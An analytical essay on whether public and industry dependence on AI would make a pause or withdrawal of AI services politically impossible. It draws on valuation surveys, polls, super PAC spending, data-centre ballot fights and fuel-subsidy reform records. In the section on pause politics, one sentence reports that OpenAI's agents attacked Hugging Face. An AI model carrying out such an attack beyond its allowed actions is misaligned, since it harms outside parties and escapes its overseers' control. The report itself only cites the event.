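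Suppose that 20 of 100 voters are heavy users who know they would each lose 5 in a pause. The other 80 would each lose 1 because services would become more expensive, but the pause would also save 20 of them from losing 11 each in a layoff. Each of the 80 expects a net gain of $11 \times 20/80 - 1 = 1.75$, so the pause passes by 80 votes to 20.

Keeping the pause in place could be harder. Everyone notices the loss of 1, but nobody learns whether they would have been among the 20 who lost their jobs, because the layoffs never happen. People support the pause only while they believe they had at least a 1-in-11 chance of losing their job. If a few years without layoffs persuade them that the risk was smaller, they will want to repeal the pause, even though the pause may be what prevented the layoffs.

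However, voters do learn something after a legislature rejects a pause, because AI keeps developing and they see from layoffs and accidents what they have to fear from it. The legislature may therefore face a better-informed public the next time it votes on a pause. Fernandez and Rodrik, by contrast, assume that nothing new comes to light when a reform fails, because the old situation continues.

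### What people would want for giving up AI

Economists can measure a loss in money by finding the smallest sum for which someone would give up a service, known as their willingness to accept. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered each Facebook user in a sample a single sum between $1 and $1,000 to stay off the site for a month. They carried out the choices of one in every 200 respondents, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed away, so respondents had a reason to answer honestly. Because different people received different offers, the researchers could estimate the sum that half would accept. It was about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, a difference that could be due to chance.

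They also asked American internet users about giving up whole categories of service for a year. These are the median figures for 2017:

| All services of this kind | Median sum wanted for a year without them |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Instant messaging | $155 |

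No money changed hands in this part of the study, so the amounts are less reliable than the ranking. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why the top amounts are so high. Many people need search and email for their jobs, and respondents had to consider losing every provider at once, with no substitute. Withdrawing a service differs from a recall in the same way, since a recall leaves people with substitutes.

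Students in a European laboratory wanted a median of €536 to give up one messaging app, WhatsApp, for one month. In interviews, they said they used it to coordinate with family, friends and colleagues. The American respondents, who wanted $155 to go a whole year without any instant messaging, may have had other ways to coordinate. The samples are too different for a strict comparison, but such a gap would be expected if a service's value depends largely on how much people have arranged around it.

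In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for one month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. The average sum users wanted rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median rose from about $3 to about $11. A July 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total value to American users at $183 billion a year, up from $172 billion in March. The increase came from new users, since the value per user fell slightly.

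Eleven dollars a month comes to $132 a year, less than the $155 that the median respondent wanted in 2017 for giving up instant messaging for a year. The comparison is rough, because a year without AI could be harder on a person than twelve separate months without it, and the offers were again hypothetical. Still, the typical AI user of 2026 seems far less attached to AI than the typical internet user of 2017 was to search.

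The average sum people wanted for giving up AI was about eleven times the median because a minority value it very highly. About 12% refused to give it up even for $500. If that share holds across the 115 million users that Brynjolfsson and colleagues count, about 14 million Americans would refuse. These people probably matter more politically than the median user, who would hardly notice the loss. How often someone used AI was the best predictor of the sum they wanted, and regular users' median was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users'.

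Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued access to AI, and people who used several tools did not value it more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. If so, the average user would lose fairly little from the recall of a single model.

The surveys leave out most of what firms would lose, because employees answer only for themselves. Each respondent also has to imagine giving up AI while everyone else keeps it.

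### Quitting alone and quitting together

The payment people require to give up a service can depend on whether others might give it up too. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, students required $55 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. The averages fell to $39 and $37 when students considered leaving after other participants at their university had also received an offer to leave.

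The researchers then asked about closing the accounts of all the participating students at once, including the respondent's own. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for this to happen and Instagram users would pay $6. About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to pay something.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and some simple algebra shows how it works. Let $u(x, X)$ be how well off a person is when a share $X$ of other people use the product, with $x = 1$ if the person uses it too and $x = 0$ if not. Set $u(0,0)$, a world without the product, to zero. For a free product,

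$$\text{value of not quitting alone} = u(1,X) - u(0,X)$$

$$\text{value of the product existing} = u(1,X)$$

For TikTok, the first value is $55 and the second is −$24. So $u(0,X)$ must be −$79, meaning that a student who is left out while others use TikTok is $79 worse off than if TikTok did not exist. The $55 measures how much students want to avoid being left out, and is not evidence that TikTok itself is good for them. When the researchers asked people why they used a platform they wished would disappear, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

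Most students would have paid for a ban on TikTok, though from the $55 figure alone one would expect them to fight it. Non-users can add to the support for a ban. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that the average amount students would pay for a campus without TikTok rises to $43 when those who don't use it are included.

The students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology. When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, the value people placed on the apps fell if everyone was to lose them, but it stayed large and positive because a map is useful whether or not anyone else has one.

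These results call for caution because only about half of the people who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been unusually tired of social media. Respondents in the Instagram survey thought the mass deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening. The four-week deactivation period was also short.

### AI in school and at work

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 2,000 parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. Each parent answered for four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Parents offered over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

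Some of the parents also read about the experiment in which students did worse on unassisted exams after unrestricted access to GPT-4. This made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but barely changed what they would pay. It also made them more likely to prefer that no student be allowed to use AI. In the main experiment, 57% of them preferred this, compared with 44% of the parents who had not read the warning.

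This is weaker evidence of a trap than the TikTok study. Without the warning, most parents did not want a ban, and the ban question was hypothetical, while the subscription question involved real money. Half the respondents failed a comprehension test and never reached the experiment. Students may also differ from parents in their views. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at Middlebury College in Vermont, found that students viewed AI's effect on their learning positively, and that AI use was higher in groups where more students held this view. Someone who thinks AI helps them learn would lose from a ban even if it covered every student in the country.

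At work, AI is probably like TikTok in some uses and like a map in others. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a contract in half the time and goes home early benefits whether or not other lawyers use it. A job applicant who uses AI to polish a cover letter because all the other applicants do might have the same chance of getting the job, with less work, if nobody could use it. Researchers could separate the two kinds of use by repeating the TikTok experiment with employees, asking first how much money they would want for losing AI alone, and then how much they would want if their colleagues and competitors lost it too.

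The limited evidence about fear of missing out at work suggests that it is not the main reason workers keep using AI. HRD's *Many workers fear AI dependency more than job loss* reports a survey of 1,000 full-time American employees, in which 74% worried more about becoming too dependent on AI than about falling behind in adopting it. This also suggests that some workers would accept limits on AI. A marketing agency conducted the survey, so I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

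When TikTok is closed across a campus, most of the people a student is afraid of missing out on lose it too. But if one country paused AI services, an exporter there would still feel that it was quitting alone, because its foreign rivals could keep using them.

### Public support for slowing down

Americans' use of AI has grown, and if that growth were already turning people against restraint, one might expect polls to show it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of American adults who use AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, and daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily.

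Most Americans nevertheless think that AI is moving too fast:

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), in which another 16% were not sure. The second comes from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), except for one figure from the Associated Press's report on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China.

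Workers, too, are using AI more and worrying about it more. In February 2026, 18% of American workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to Gallup findings reported by LatestLY. About half used AI at work once a year or not at all. The journalist Linley Sanders (2026) reports from the same poll that many of the non-users preferred to work without it, objected on ethical grounds or worried about their data.

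These results count against the idea that use quickly creates opposition to restraint, but they don't refute it. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast has not agreed to give anything up. Slower development is most like a training pause, which leaves today's services running. A tougher question would be whether people would support a measure that doubled the price of their chatbot or switched it off. Support for slowing down might also have been even higher if fewer people had started using AI.

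The published summaries of these polls mostly divide people by party and age, so they give little evidence on whether daily users are less likely than non-users to want a slowdown. Age is a poor stand-in for use, and the results by age conflict. YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour a slower pace. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found Generation Z the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs.

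Even a clear correlation between AI use and opposition to a pause would not show that dependence causes the opposition. Daily users might oppose a pause because they have come to depend on AI, or because people who were enthusiastic about AI from the start both use it more and oppose limits. Occupation could produce the same pattern, since programmers use AI heavily and may also have more faith in technology. Use might even increase support for a pause, if translators who work with AI all day are the first to see how little work is left for them. These effects could cancel out and leave no correlation.

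A better study would follow the same people over several years to see whether their views changed after they began to use AI. An experiment would be better still. Researchers could give free subscriptions to a random half of a group and ask everyone a year later about a pause. An offer like OpenAI's free year in India could have served as such an experiment if the company had made some randomly chosen users wait for it.

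### Is a pause bad politics?

Broad support in polls doesn't guarantee a law. In *Press Play To Continue*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a pause is bad politics even for people whose only aim is to prevent a catastrophe. Leicht was responding to a bill for a moratorium on new data centres, which Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez had introduced the week before.

The first part of the argument is that a pause is unlikely to win enough votes in the Senate. It appeals to the populist left and right, and ideas that start there rarely win over the moderates whose votes a bill needs. Moderates can also gain by attacking a pause, since condemning it is an easy way to show that their own AI proposals are not hostile to growth. Leicht notes that moderate Democrats called the bill "idiocy" and "China First" within hours.

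Leicht then argues that a domestic pause without an international treaty would be worse than no pause. To pass, the pause would need the support of people worried about jobs, electricity, the environment and the power of technology companies, all of whom have bigger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe. With an election approaching, Leicht expects these groups to take a domestic moratorium as a quick win and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and talent would then move abroad, and development would resume somewhere with less democratic control.

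Users' dependence plays almost no part in this. Leicht's obstacles would remain if nobody had ever used a chatbot.

Supporters of a pause can reply that the politics will change. Leicht suggests they may be counting on a "warning shot", a serious accident or near miss, to make proposals acceptable that are unlikely today. Job losses could do the same more gradually. Both would make harm from AI visible. A working service would then lose one of its main political advantages, which is that people can see its benefits but haven't seen the danger.

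Events since then give this reply some support. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Senator Sanders moved from calling for a moratorium on data centres to calling for a pause on AI development, and more than 1,200 laboratory employees asked for the means to slow development. Leicht had argued that the pause movement had no moderate wing that could benefit from its pressure. In September Amodei called for slower progress without a halt to training, which is milder than a pause. Executives can't provide the missing Senate votes, however.

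Public opinion moved less. The share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast was almost the same in September as in February, though the two polls used different wording. The attack may have made people who were already worried care more about the issue, which neither question measured. Politicians also have room to take up the issue, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job with AI.

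Anger over jobs may not turn into support for a pause. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry about AI is losing work to self-driving trucks. A law that required a human in every cab would address that worry without slowing AI research. Leicht expects moderates to take a similar approach, adopting the message about jobs without the one about catastrophe.

Layoffs also make employers dependent on AI while angering the workers who lose their jobs. When an insurer replaces forty clerks with an AI agent, the clerks have a new reason to support restraint, which the insurer now has more reason to resist. The clerks have more votes, but they are harder to organize because they now work in different places or not at all, while the insurer probably already belongs to a trade association.

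## Who gains from continued AI services and how they defend them

The insurer's advantage over its former clerks fits a pattern the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who would all gain from a policy may not campaign for it, because each gets the benefit whether or not they help. The problem is worst in large groups whose members each have little at stake.

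Suppose a limit on chip sales would cost five companies $200 million each and would be worth $20 to each of 100 million households. Together, the households have twice as much at stake as the companies. But if a campaign against the limit costs $10 million, any one of the companies would find it worth funding alone. Few households would spend an afternoon campaigning for the limit to gain $20, especially since they would get the $20 anyway if others campaigned successfully.

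Olson accepted that large groups can organise when only members get benefits such as insurance, or when people have to join in order to work. A transport union that controls the bus routes can make drivers join, but no organisation has similar power over chatbot users.

### When the gain is already in the price

In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), the economist Gordon Tullock explained why the people who defend a privilege often aren't getting rich from it.

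Suppose a city allows only 1,000 taxis, and the shortage lets each licence holder earn $20,000 a year more than they otherwise could. If investors want a 5% return, a licence will sell for

$$\frac{\$20{,}000}{0.05} = \$400{,}000.$$

The first holders, who got their licences free, are $400,000 better off. Someone who buys a licence later pays $400,000 and earns an extra $20,000 a year, the same 5% they could have earned elsewhere. If the city lifts the limit years after the first holders have sold, the buyer loses $400,000. If they borrowed $300,000 to buy the licence, they still owe it.

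The limit costs two million passengers $20 million a year, which is only $10 each. So the owners will fight to keep a privilege that no longer makes them unusually well off, and the city must ruin them, buy them out or leave the limit in place.

AI companies' share prices work in a similar way, although the companies hold no such licence. Someone who buys shares in a chip maker today pays for the growth that other investors already expect. The buyer earns an ordinary return if that growth arrives, but if a government prevents it, they take a large loss even though they never made an unusual profit.

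### How a benefit gathers defenders

*Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), by the political scientist Paul Pierson, examines Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's attempts to cut social programmes. Most of the programmes survived, even though the labour unions that had helped to create many of them were in decline. The programmes had created new defenders, including the people who received the benefits and the organisations that had grown up around the programmes.

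One of the exceptions was Britain's earnings-related state pension, which began only in 1978. Thatcher's government cut it heavily in 1986, when few pensioners were drawing much from it. A social programme, like the technologies in Collingridge's dilemma, is easier to change while it is young.

*The Political Economy of Energy Subsidy Reform* (Inchauste and Victor, 2017), a World Bank study of more than 30 reform attempts in four countries, describes a similar life cycle for fuel subsidies. A government starts by holding down a price to protect poor consumers, often because it already controls many prices and has no way to send people money. The subsidy costs little at first but grows as world prices or consumption rise. Large users organise to protect it, while politicians who fear losing an election extend it to more of the public. The large users are by then what this literature would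 call entrenched beneficiaries, groups that gain from an arrangement and are organised well enough to defend it.

How a government can remove a subsidy depends on who benefits from it. If most of the money goes to an organised group, the government has to isolate that group or offer it something it likes better. If the benefits are spread across the public, the government has to convince people that they will get something in return. Inchauste and Victor think this is probably harder, because people can see a low price at the pump but can't yet see the clinic that the savings might pay for. The hardest subsidies to remove are those that benefit both an organised group and the public. In the four countries, governments made such sweeping cuts only alongside other social reforms.

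Inchauste and Victor deliberately chose countries where subsidies were large and politically contested, so the life cycle may be less common elsewhere.

### Cooking gas in the Dominican Republic

An organised group can gain from a reform it fails to stop, as happened in the Dominican Republic. For years the government kept the price of liquefied petroleum gas, which Dominicans use for cooking and running taxis, below the world price. In 2003 it fixed the price at 25 pesos a gallon. A financial crisis then made the currency fall sharply, and a gallon would have cost more than 50 pesos at the world price. The government announced in 2004 that it would restrict the subsidy to poor households, but it didn't do so until 2008.

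By then oil prices had soared and President Leonel Fernández had just won re-election. The government ended the general subsidy and gave each household in roughly the poorest 40% of the population 228 pesos a month, enough for six gallons of gas. Middle-class households got nothing and didn't protest. They had little to lose, since a typical family bought one tank every two and a half months.

The Dominican press called the transport unions "los dueños del país", the owners of the country, and Fernández personally attended several meetings with them. Drivers of gas-powered taxis received 3,420 pesos a month, fifteen times what a poor household received. The unions wanted this money paid through them. Officials feared that it would not reach the drivers, so they built a register and paid the drivers directly. About 21,700 drivers signed up, and 14,640 qualified.

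The unions did better with diesel. At almost the same time, Fernández gave them a monthly quantity of subsidised diesel, which union leaders could divide among their drivers as they chose. In 2011 the government also exempted their fuel from a consumption tax for three months, then repeatedly extended the exemption. By the end of that year the diesel subsidy had cost 1.5 billion pesos, more than twice what the government spent on the taxi drivers.

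The reform still saved money. The gas subsidy had cost 0.5% of GDP in 2008, and by the end of 2011 the programmes that replaced it, including the diesel, cost less than 0.2%. The true saving was somewhat smaller because the unions also won an exemption from tariffs on imported vehicles. Nobody has worked out what the tax breaks cost.

So the unions were powerful enough to make the government concede more for the reform, but not to prevent it. Under an AI pause, a similar concession might be a nominally temporary exemption for a cloud company's largest customers that the government renews every year.

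### The AI equivalents

Several groups would lose from restrictions on AI, but they would not all lose from the same ones.

| Group | Loss in a training pause | Loss in a service withdrawal | Ability to organise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Sales of future models, partly offset by lower training costs | Most of their revenue | High |
| Chip makers | Orders for expansion | Most orders for AI chips | High |
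| Cloud firms | Rent from training | Rent from all AI customers | High |
| Shareholders and pension savers | Part of the value of their shares | A larger part | Low, but politicians watch the stock market |
| Towns with data centres | New construction, and perhaps later tax revenue | Tax revenue and jobs | Moderate, through local officials |
| Businesses built on AI | Expected improvements | The product they sell | Moderate, through trade associations |

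In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that the US spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. Seven companies closely tied to this construction account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. A teacher whose pension fund holds the whole stock market therefore has a stake in all seven.

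Local governments can come to depend on AI through their budgets. Data centres provide more than a third of general revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of them. Much of this comes from a tax on the computers, whose taxable value falls quickly as they age. A training pause could therefore reduce the county's revenue even if every data centre stayed open, because companies that stopped expanding would buy fewer new computers.

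### How much growth depends on AI

Estimates of what AI investment adds to the US economy vary widely. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that it added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*). The government's first estimate of annualized growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). If Slok's figure applied to that quarter, AI investment would account for more than a third of growth.

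But much of this investment pays for equipment made abroad, and imports don't add to American GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and AI-related imports had roughly equal and opposite effects on third-quarter growth. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the boom's effect, assuming that 75% of the extra data-centre spending went on imports. He estimated that the construction had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3% since mid-2024, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom.

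If the construction stopped and the stock gains vanished, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the next. Furman stresses that this is one model's estimate, and a stock market panic could be worse. But if the estimate is roughly right, a government could halt the boom without causing a recession.

Home builders and buyers might benefit from a slowdown in the AI boom. The boom has pushed up interest rates, and Rainey reports that investment in housing fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter as data centres squeezed out home building. But builders and buyers are unlikely to campaign for a slowdown, because the link between chip orders and mortgage rates is hard to see.

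Politicians may respond more to headline figures than to the accounting behind them. On the day the 3.4% growth figure came out, President Trump told reporters the country was "doing unbelievably well". A president who believes AI is producing a third of that growth will be reluctant to pause it, whatever the Federal Reserve's model implies.

### Why investors lose when users don't

Share prices depend on what investors expect to happen later, so a training pause could lower them at once. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $D$ per share next year, the payment will grow at a rate $g$ forever, and investors want a return of $r$. The share is worth

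$$P = \frac{D}{r-g}.$$

If investors require an 8% return, a share that will pay $2 next year, with payments growing 6% a year after that, is worth $100. If a permanent pause cuts growth to 3%, the share falls to $40. The company still serves the same customers and still pays $2 next year, but its owners have lost 60% of the value of their shares.

A temporary pause would cost investors far less. If growth fell to 3% for two years and then returned to 6%, the share would be worth about $95. Investors would mainly fear that a short pause might become a long one, so a credible end date would calm them. Such a date would be hard to set for a pause meant to last until researchers solve a safety problem, since nobody knows when they will.

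Chip makers are more exposed because much of their business comes from customers adding capacity. For example, a cloud company with 100,000 AI chips might replace 20,000 a year and add another 30,000. If it stopped growing, its orders would drop from 50,000 chips to 20,000, a fall of 60%, while its own customers would notice no change. User demand might sustain some expansion, but a cap on computing power would stop it by design.

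These investors will probably fight a training pause even if users are indifferent. Barnett adds that people who run AI companies tend to be the strongest believers in the benefits of advanced AI, and expects them to lobby against restraint as they have against regulation. Barnett also expects company influence to make public dependence a bigger obstacle, since the companies could use their AI systems to shape opinion.

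### What the money bought in 2026

The industry's best-known political fund is Leading the Future, which supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. It launched in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. The super PACs reported raising $50.8 million by the end of that year in their filings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). NOTUS reports the network's own figure of $125 million for the second half of 2025, which also counts affiliated nonprofit groups.

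The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. American data-centre investment totals that much about every 50 minutes, so the industry could afford to spend far more if it felt threatened.

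Leading the Future gained little from its spending. The network spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Bores lost, but to an opponent who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the most the network spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

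By late October the industry's funds had largely withdrawn from close races. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future was spending mostly on safe seats, where money can't change the result but may earn a future legislator's goodwill.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the same tactic in the cryptocurrency industry. White argues that crypto funds get much of their influence from legislators' fear of what the funds could do in the next election, and that this fear is weaker now that many of the funds' expensive bets have failed. The same is probably true of AI funds.

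An industry that loses elections can still have power. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business does best on technical issues that voters ignore. In 2026 many voters were angry about data centres, which is the kind of contest Culpepper would expect companies to lose. They might do better on technical questions, such as how officials define a "training run" or who gets an exemption.

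### Platforms and their users

A company with millions of users also gains influence through them. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), Culpepper and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen argued that consumers who rely on a platform every day become its tacit allies, so politicians hesitate to interfere with it. The company also solves Olson's problem for its users, who don't have to organise because it can send them all a message with a button to press. But Culpepper and Thelen think the alliance can break down when people start to think as citizens rather than customers, for example after a privacy scandal.

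Uber has both won and lost fights with New York City over limits on its growth. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed such a limit. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed long waits or no cars, and the city dropped the plan. Three years later, after traffic had worsened and several drivers had died by suicide, the city council froze most new licences for a year. The council did this even though Uber had far more riders by then, which should have made the company harder to restrict if dependence were all that mattered. But the freeze left existing cars on the road, so, like a cap on computing power, it took little away from people who already used the service.

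TikTok is a tougher test, because the government threatened to remove a service that about 170 million Americans used. In March 2024 Congress was considering a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, sell the app or lose access to American app stores. TikTok urged users in a message to call their representatives, and calls flooded congressional offices. A House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to 0, and some members said the calls only showed how easily the app could be used to manipulate the public. The full House passed the bill by 352 to 65, and it became law in April.

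The deadline for a sale was 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days earlier, and TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of the 18th. It came back about 14 hours later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. He did so on his first day in office, and four more times by the end of September. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way.

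TikTok never shut down again, and in January 2026 ByteDance handed control of the American app to a joint venture. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX, each took 15%, while ByteDance kept 19.9%.

TikTok's alliance with its users failed to stop the law but may have helped to stop its enforcement. Public support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 34% in early 2025, according to Pew Research Center. The users' influence is impossible to measure because other factors also worked against enforcement. Trump believed that TikTok had helped him win young voters, a major investor in ByteDance was also a major Republican donor, and the sale became part of wider negotiations with China.

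The case also complicates the evidence from the TikTok experiments with students, many of whom would have paid to have the app removed from their whole campus. If many other users felt the same way, they had reason to welcome the shutdown. But only the users who wanted TikTok back had a company to speak for them.

A government can probably change who controls a popular AI service more easily than it can switch the service off. A law that required safer models but kept a chatbot available would make it harder for the chatbot's maker to rally users against the law.

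### Divisions within the industry

Olson's logic predicts that companies will organise, but they may not all take the same side. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026, groups that favoured stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections, while those that favoured light regulation had spent $22 million. Industry money may now support politicians who favour restraint as well as oppose them.

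Even individual executives can be hard to classify as for or against limits on AI. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, then in November joined Sam Altman in calling for limits on how capable AI may become. These positions are compatible if Brockman wants one national limit instead of a patchwork of state laws. But companies that have publicly asked for limits will find it harder to argue that any limit is intolerable.

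A recall can divide the industry further. When a government withdraws one company's model, rivals can sell replacements to its customers, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. But they may also worry that their own models will be next, and defend the competitor to prevent a precedent. They are more likely to do so if their own models share the fault. A measure that covers every provider gives the companies more reason to unite, because none of them can profit from a rival's trouble.

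### Opposition to data centres

Data centres can bring jobs and property tax to the people who live near them, but residents worried about water, electricity, noise and land. In November 2026, voters in ten states faced 41 local ballot measures on data centres and backed restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building more.

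The ballot results exaggerate the opposition, because a town that is happy with its data centre has no reason to hold a vote. Still, the anger reached well beyond the towns that voted. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits it with helping Democrats win control of Congress. In Texas, the projected cost of a tax exemption for data centres had reached nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had called for a moratorium on new data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. Taxpayers usually don't notice what a subsidy costs them, but campaigners connected this one to school closures.

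Most of these voters objected to a data centre, and many of them presumably use chatbots. They might support a cap on computing power without caring whether anyone trains a more capable model. They would also feel differently about closing a data centre that already pays for the local schools.

Bans on new data centres could create their own defenders. If towns stop approving new ones while demand for AI keeps rising, existing data centres become more valuable, just as a limit on taxis raises the price of a licence. Anyone who buys a data centre at the higher price would lose money if the ban ended. Tullock's trap would then favour restraint, because some of the industry's own investors would lobby to keep the limit.

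## How often subsidy reforms fail, and what sets off unrest

Groups that organise to defend a benefit often fail to keep it. Governments have raised subsidised fuel prices hundreds of times despite opposition from drivers, unions and households, and researchers have counted how many of the increases lasted. These counts are a rough test of the strong form of the dependence argument, the claim that taking away something people rely on is politically impossible. If that were true, nearly all of these reforms would have collapsed.

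### Counting the failures

One of the largest counts of energy subsidy reforms comes from KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre. For *The Determinants of Successful Energy Subsidy Reforms*, Gasim, Agnolucci and colleagues (2024) searched news databases and found 400 episodes in which a country raised a regulated energy price, across 43 countries between 1995 and 2022. (The abstract on KAPSARC's website, listed under Gasim (2024), gives 392 episodes and 44 countries.) The researchers call a reform successful if it led to no social unrest and the government did not reverse any of it.

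Unrest followed 142 of the episodes, and governments reversed 48. Between about 55% and 64% of the episodes avoided both unrest and reversal, depending on how many of the reversals came after unrest.

In at least 95 of the 142 episodes with unrest, the government kept the price increase. IISD's *How Reforming Fossil Fuel Subsidies Can Go Wrong* recounts that Mexicans blockaded roads in 2017 over a 20% rise in petrol and diesel prices, but Gasim and colleagues record no reversal there. In one of the worst cases, unrest over a rise in the price of liquefied petroleum gas in Kazakhstan led to a reversal, the government's resignation and a two-week state of emergency in 2022.

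The record looks worse by country than by episode, since 22 of the 43 countries reversed at least one reform. Counting by episode favours governments that raise prices in small steps, because ten small increases that last count as ten successes, while one large increase that is reversed counts as one failure. Uzbekistan alone accounts for 29 episodes without unrest.

In 2013 the IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, reviewed 28 reforms, far fewer than the later count. It judged 12 successful, 5 unsuccessful and 11 partially successful, meaning that they cut subsidies for at least a year but left them a continuing problem. Six of the 7 electricity reforms fully succeeded, compared with 5 of the 19 fuel reforms. But the IMF chose its countries to include a mix of outcomes, so these shares are weak evidence of how often reforms succeed in general.

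A reform can also fail without anyone repealing it. *Political leadership has limited impact on fossil fuel taxes and subsidies* (Martinez-Alvarez, Hazlett and colleagues, 2022) tracked monthly petrol prices in 19 oil-exporting countries with long-standing subsidies. It counted every price rise of at least 10% in a month as a reform, and a reform as failed once the subsidy returned to its old size. The average reform lasted 18 months. Most failures happened because the world oil price rose while the new domestic price stayed fixed, or because inflation and a falling currency reduced the new price's real value.

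A newer study, *Fossil fuel subsidy reforms have become more fragile* (Mahdavi, Ross and Simoni, 2025), found that reforms lasted even less time. It compared reforms before and after 2016. Governments attempted them more often in the later period, but the share that lasted a full year fell from 45% to 30%, Mahdavi said in Resources Radio's *Understanding Fossil Fuel Subsidies around the World with Paasha Mahdavi*. According to Energyworth Online's summary of the study, *Fuel subsidy reforms misfire in most oil-producing countries*, governments cancelled a third of the reforms outright, and the most ambitious were the most likely to fail.

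| Study | Reforms counted | What counts as failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasim and colleagues | 400 in 43 countries, 1995–2022 | The government reversed it | 12% |
| Gasim and colleagues | The same 400 | Unrest followed | 36% |
| IMF | 28 selected cases | The government soon rolled it back | 18% |
| Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues | 118 in 19 countries, 1990–2015 | The government openly reversed it within five years | 15% |
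| Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues | The same 118 | The subsidy returned to its old size within five years | 87% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | Reforms in 21 countries, 2016–2023 | The reform was gone within three years | 91% |

A government that backed down over an AI pause would be making what these studies call an open reversal. Between an eighth and a third of subsidy reforms ended that way, depending on the sample. These rates are good evidence that dependence has a political cost, but they give little support to the claim that the cost is always prohibitive.

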